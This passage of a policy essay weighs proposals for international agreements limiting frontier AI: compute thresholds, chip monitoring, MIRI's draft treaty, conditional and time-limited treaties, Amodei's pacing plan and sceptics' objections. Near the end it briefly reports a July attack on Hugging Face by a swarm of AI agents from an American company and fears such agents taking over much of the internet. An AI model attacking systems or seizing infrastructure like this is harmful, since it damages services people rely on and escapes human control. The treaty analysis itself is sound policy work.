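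The small number of leading AI developers should make an agreement easier. Most of them are in the United States and China, and they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The ozone negotiators had a similar advantage because few companies made CFCs. But the number of AI developers would not stay small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore start an agreement, but they would soon need other countries to join.

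Private ownership makes an AI treaty harder to carry out, because a government can order its own army to comply with a weapons treaty but may need to pass a law before it can bind AI companies. Unlike the CFC manufacturers, these companies have no substitute to sell in place of more capable systems. They do share the manufacturers' interest in rules that also restrain competitors, which may partly explain why several AI company leaders have called for common limits.

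AI is also worth far more to governments than blinding lasers were. Governments expect it to strengthen their economies, intelligence services and armed forces. In November 2026 they would not commit to a binding text on autonomous weapons, and a limit on the most capable general systems would require them to give up more.

An AI treaty could be difficult or fairly practical to verify, depending on what inspectors have to check. They can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but an improved algorithm is harder to detect because it is only a file. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and finds that weak verification can be disastrous. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, kept a weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it. The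 United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might have revealed companies' secrets. By contrast, the first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each country station inspectors around the clock at certain facilities of the other. Governments have accepted intrusive checks when they thought the stakes were high enough, although Russia stopped inspections under a later START treaty in 2022.

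AI would also keep changing under a treaty. A mine banned in 1997 is still the same mine, but a fixed limit on training computation gets looser every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a training run at the limit would achieve 3.6 times as much after fourteen months. Even adjustments under the Montreal Protocol take at least a year because of notice periods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some researchers want to revise AI thresholds every couple of months. Governments could do that only by giving a technical body real decision-making power, and such delegation helped turn the United States against Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention.

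Finally, there is no agreed account of the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task, and the rest gave a lower one. The ozone negotiators acted before scientists had explained the hole over Antarctica, but they knew which chemicals they were worried about. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only when each was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux doubts that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what makes AI stable.

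### An agreement between the United States and China first

Each extra party tends to lengthen a negotiation, so one proposal begins with the two governments that matter most. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, want the United States and China to lead a coalition against building it. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council and would verify each other's compliance independently. They would then attract other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions.

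A small negotiation still needs two willing governments. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that China does not overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

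This dispute has a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused, and one common explanation is that it saw the plan as a way to lock in American superiority. An AI agreement that preserved the American lead would face the same objection. MIRI's proposal avoids it, but acknowledges that the United States would have to give up its lead. Any bargain therefore has to overcome either Chinese suspicion or American reluctance, and negotiating among fewer countries solves neither problem.

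### Drafting the text before governments want it

MIRI has also published the full text of an agreement, with commentary and a plan for introducing it in stages. MIRI admits that the political will for it does not exist, but wants governments to have a draft to negotiate from if that changes.

The draft works mainly by controlling computation. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the draft would forbid companies from repeating some training runs they have already completed, though they could keep using existing models.

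To enforce these limits, governments would find existing chips through supply records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show what each chip was doing. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise use them to get around the limit with less computation. This restriction would probably be the hardest to enforce and the most likely to anger scientists.

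Other treaties give this approach some support, since negotiators of the test ban and the nuclear accident convention began with texts written before governments were ready to agree. Those texts went out of date slowly, however. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods of developing AI could make their design less effective, and a text written long in advance might become outdated, as Part XI did. The work on locating chips and confirming how people use them seems more likely to last than any particular threshold, and it takes time that negotiators would not have in a crisis.

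### Treaties with conditions and exits

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would impose strict oversight only when a model crossed a threshold. Auditors would then examine the model, the developer's security and how the company was run. An international network of government AI safety institutes could halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger might accept such a treaty more readily than a ban, since it would give up little unless evidence of danger appeared.

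The initial trigger in this proposal is training computation, although governments' real concern is capability. Regulators can estimate computation before training starts, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Proposals for international agreements disagree on the threshold, and those Scholefield and colleagues found range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The campaign group PauseAI also includes in its threshold capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, but admits that this would be hard to enforce.

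The decision to halt development would still depend on tests of capability, which are unreliable because a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make it dangerous. He suggests trials that would show whether it is, such as checking whether non-experts with an AI system can do the work needed to make a biological weapon. Without such evidence, a government would probably contest any decision to stop one of its own companies, and countries would have to begin the negotiation they had avoided at the start once the threshold was crossed.

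Another way to reduce the commitment is to say in advance how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. For AI he recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. The parties would then raise the limit on computation in steps.

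Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond. The notice period is shorter than in about 70% of the 86 agreements he compares it with, and two months shorter than the mine ban's.

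Exit terms could make negotiations quicker if Fearon is right that governments bargain longer over lasting agreements. But Finke points out that companies could use the time under the limits to prepare for a burst of development after they expired. Companies could also lobby for an early end, while others might try to keep the limits after they had stopped being useful. An expert council could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but a government might resent leaving that decision to experts who weighed the risks differently. A short treaty also doesn't solve the problem of verification, since a state planning to leave in two years has, if anything, more reason to prepare in secret.

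### Starting with general rules or national laws

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most practical form for global rules, but warn that many have been ineffective. They propose a hybrid with a broad scope and, from the outset, firm obligations on the few questions where states already agree, rather than general promises alone.

A framework agreement on AI that starts with the issues on which governments already agree avoids the delays of a package deal, but those issues may not include the most dangerous ones. Without a target date for its first protocol, like the one the ozone negotiators set, the framework could take up years of diplomatic effort and give governments an excuse to postpone stricter rules.

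A country can pass its own laws without other governments' consent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a general duty to pace development. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with roughly the same access as a company's employees. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September recommends similar steps. Amodei argues that such practices spread because skilled workers and customers prefer responsible companies, a process he calls a "race to the top".

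But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if safety measures slow a company or country down, the most reckless competitors gain ground and the others lower their standards to keep up. A national law cannot prevent this abroad, and voluntary promises can fail even at home. Amodei concedes that passing laws takes time. Still, national AI laws could make a later treaty easier, as national rules did for CFCs, and would give governments inspectors and records that an international system could use.

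### Slowing development to gain time

AI developers could slow down if diplomacy cannot keep up with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes doing this in three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea.

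Amodei argues for acting now because AI has begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and because he regards the July attack on Hugging Face as a warning to the whole industry. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Today's models are well suited to that research, and he thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

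A year or two would also be long enough to negotiate many treaties, although not to secure a mandate for the negotiations. AI would still advance while negotiators worked, but a slowdown would make the change much smaller. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 over the fourteen months that the mine ban took, instead of 11.

Critics disagree about whether this goes too far or not far enough. Scher and colleagues think the only acceptable course is to halt the advance towards superintelligence, since nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Using a slowdown to gain time for diplomacy is also somewhat circular. Amodei's second step raises legal problems that need government support,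 and his third step is itself an international agreement. To gain time for a treaty, companies would have to slow down before one existed, and those that did would risk losing ground to any that refused.

### Whether AI could speed up negotiations

The mismatch argument assumes that diplomacy will stay slow while everything else accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether AI might speed up diplomacy too. AI diplomats could search for bargains that human negotiators miss, and cheaper monitoring could make promises easier to trust. Governments often hide how much they would concede, because admitting it weakens their position. Two AI delegates could exchange this information, agree on terms and then delete everything except the deal.

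MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that AI would speed up treaties enough. They write that new treaties and institutions can take years "in ways that wouldn't necessarily be dramatically sped up by superintelligence". People would still have to understand and accept the result, and institutions keep to fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, a key American meeting on approving a vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to announce it at least 15 days ahead. They suggest that if technology moved ten times faster while people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

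Faster decisions might also be worse. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Past negotiations suggest where AI could help. It could have shortened the weeks that Law of the Sea delegates spent matching texts in six languages, and perhaps the longer search for compromises among 25 subjects. It would have helped less when governments wanted incompatible things. In early 1963, for example, no number of nuclear inspections was acceptable to both Kennedy and Khrushchev, so even a broker who knew both limits could not have found a compromise. AI also could not have prevented the change of American government in 1981 or made parliaments ratify sooner. And a government would have to trust that an AI delegate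 built by its rival's companies would erase what it had learned.

Waiting for better AI advice also has a drawback. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, though it is weaker if one government is confident of winning, because a country that puts its chances at 80 per cent will want much more than 20 per cent.

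### The case against AI treaties

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the United States should refuse binding limits on AI even if it could negotiate them quickly. McBride and Thierer say that the country leads the world in AI and gains economic and military strength from that lead. They argue that a treaty would restrict the leader most, giving rivals time to catch up or overtake it. They also consider many of the alleged dangers exaggerated and point to AI's benefits for science, medicine and defence. They think it is sensible to talk to other governments about safety, but not to accept formal constraints.

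Another argument against an AI treaty is that governments could not say what it would be for. Nuclear agreements were clearly meant to stop the weapons from spreading. People disagree even within one country about what makes an AI system "safe" or "fair", so countries with different political values have little chance of agreeing. Limits on what AI systems may say or know could also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding text on military AI.

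They also object that compliance with an AI treaty would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons require rare or bulky components that inspectors can look for, but McBride and Thierer expect training advanced AI to become cheaper, which would allow many more developers to do it. Inspectors would probably need access to models, data and secret code, and companies had already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access. The two argue that without adequate checks, states that feel threatened will cheat. In their view, authoritarian governments would join the talks mainly to weaken international norms, while democracies that kept their word would fall behind.

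Some of the sceptics' arguments are stronger than others. A treaty could limit training runs or require accident reports without defining a "fair" AI system, and inspectors might be able to check chips without reading a company's code. Companies have also become more open to outsiders since January 2025, though admitting evaluators they chose is very different from admitting a rival government's inspectors. The claim that agreements never bind authoritarian states is too strong. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 test ban, and other countries could have detected most violations. But it also ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no inspections, which supports the sceptics.

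Their point about falling costs is harder to answer. If a small group could eventually train a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers, no treaty based on counting chips would work for long. Scher and colleagues accept that more efficient algorithms and the spread of hardware could defeat their own plan, which is one reason they want governments to act soon.

The disagreement also depends on what people fear. McBride and Thierer mainly fear that a hostile country will lead in AI, and an American lead does protect against that. It protects much less against losing control of a system, which could happen first in the leading country; the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company.
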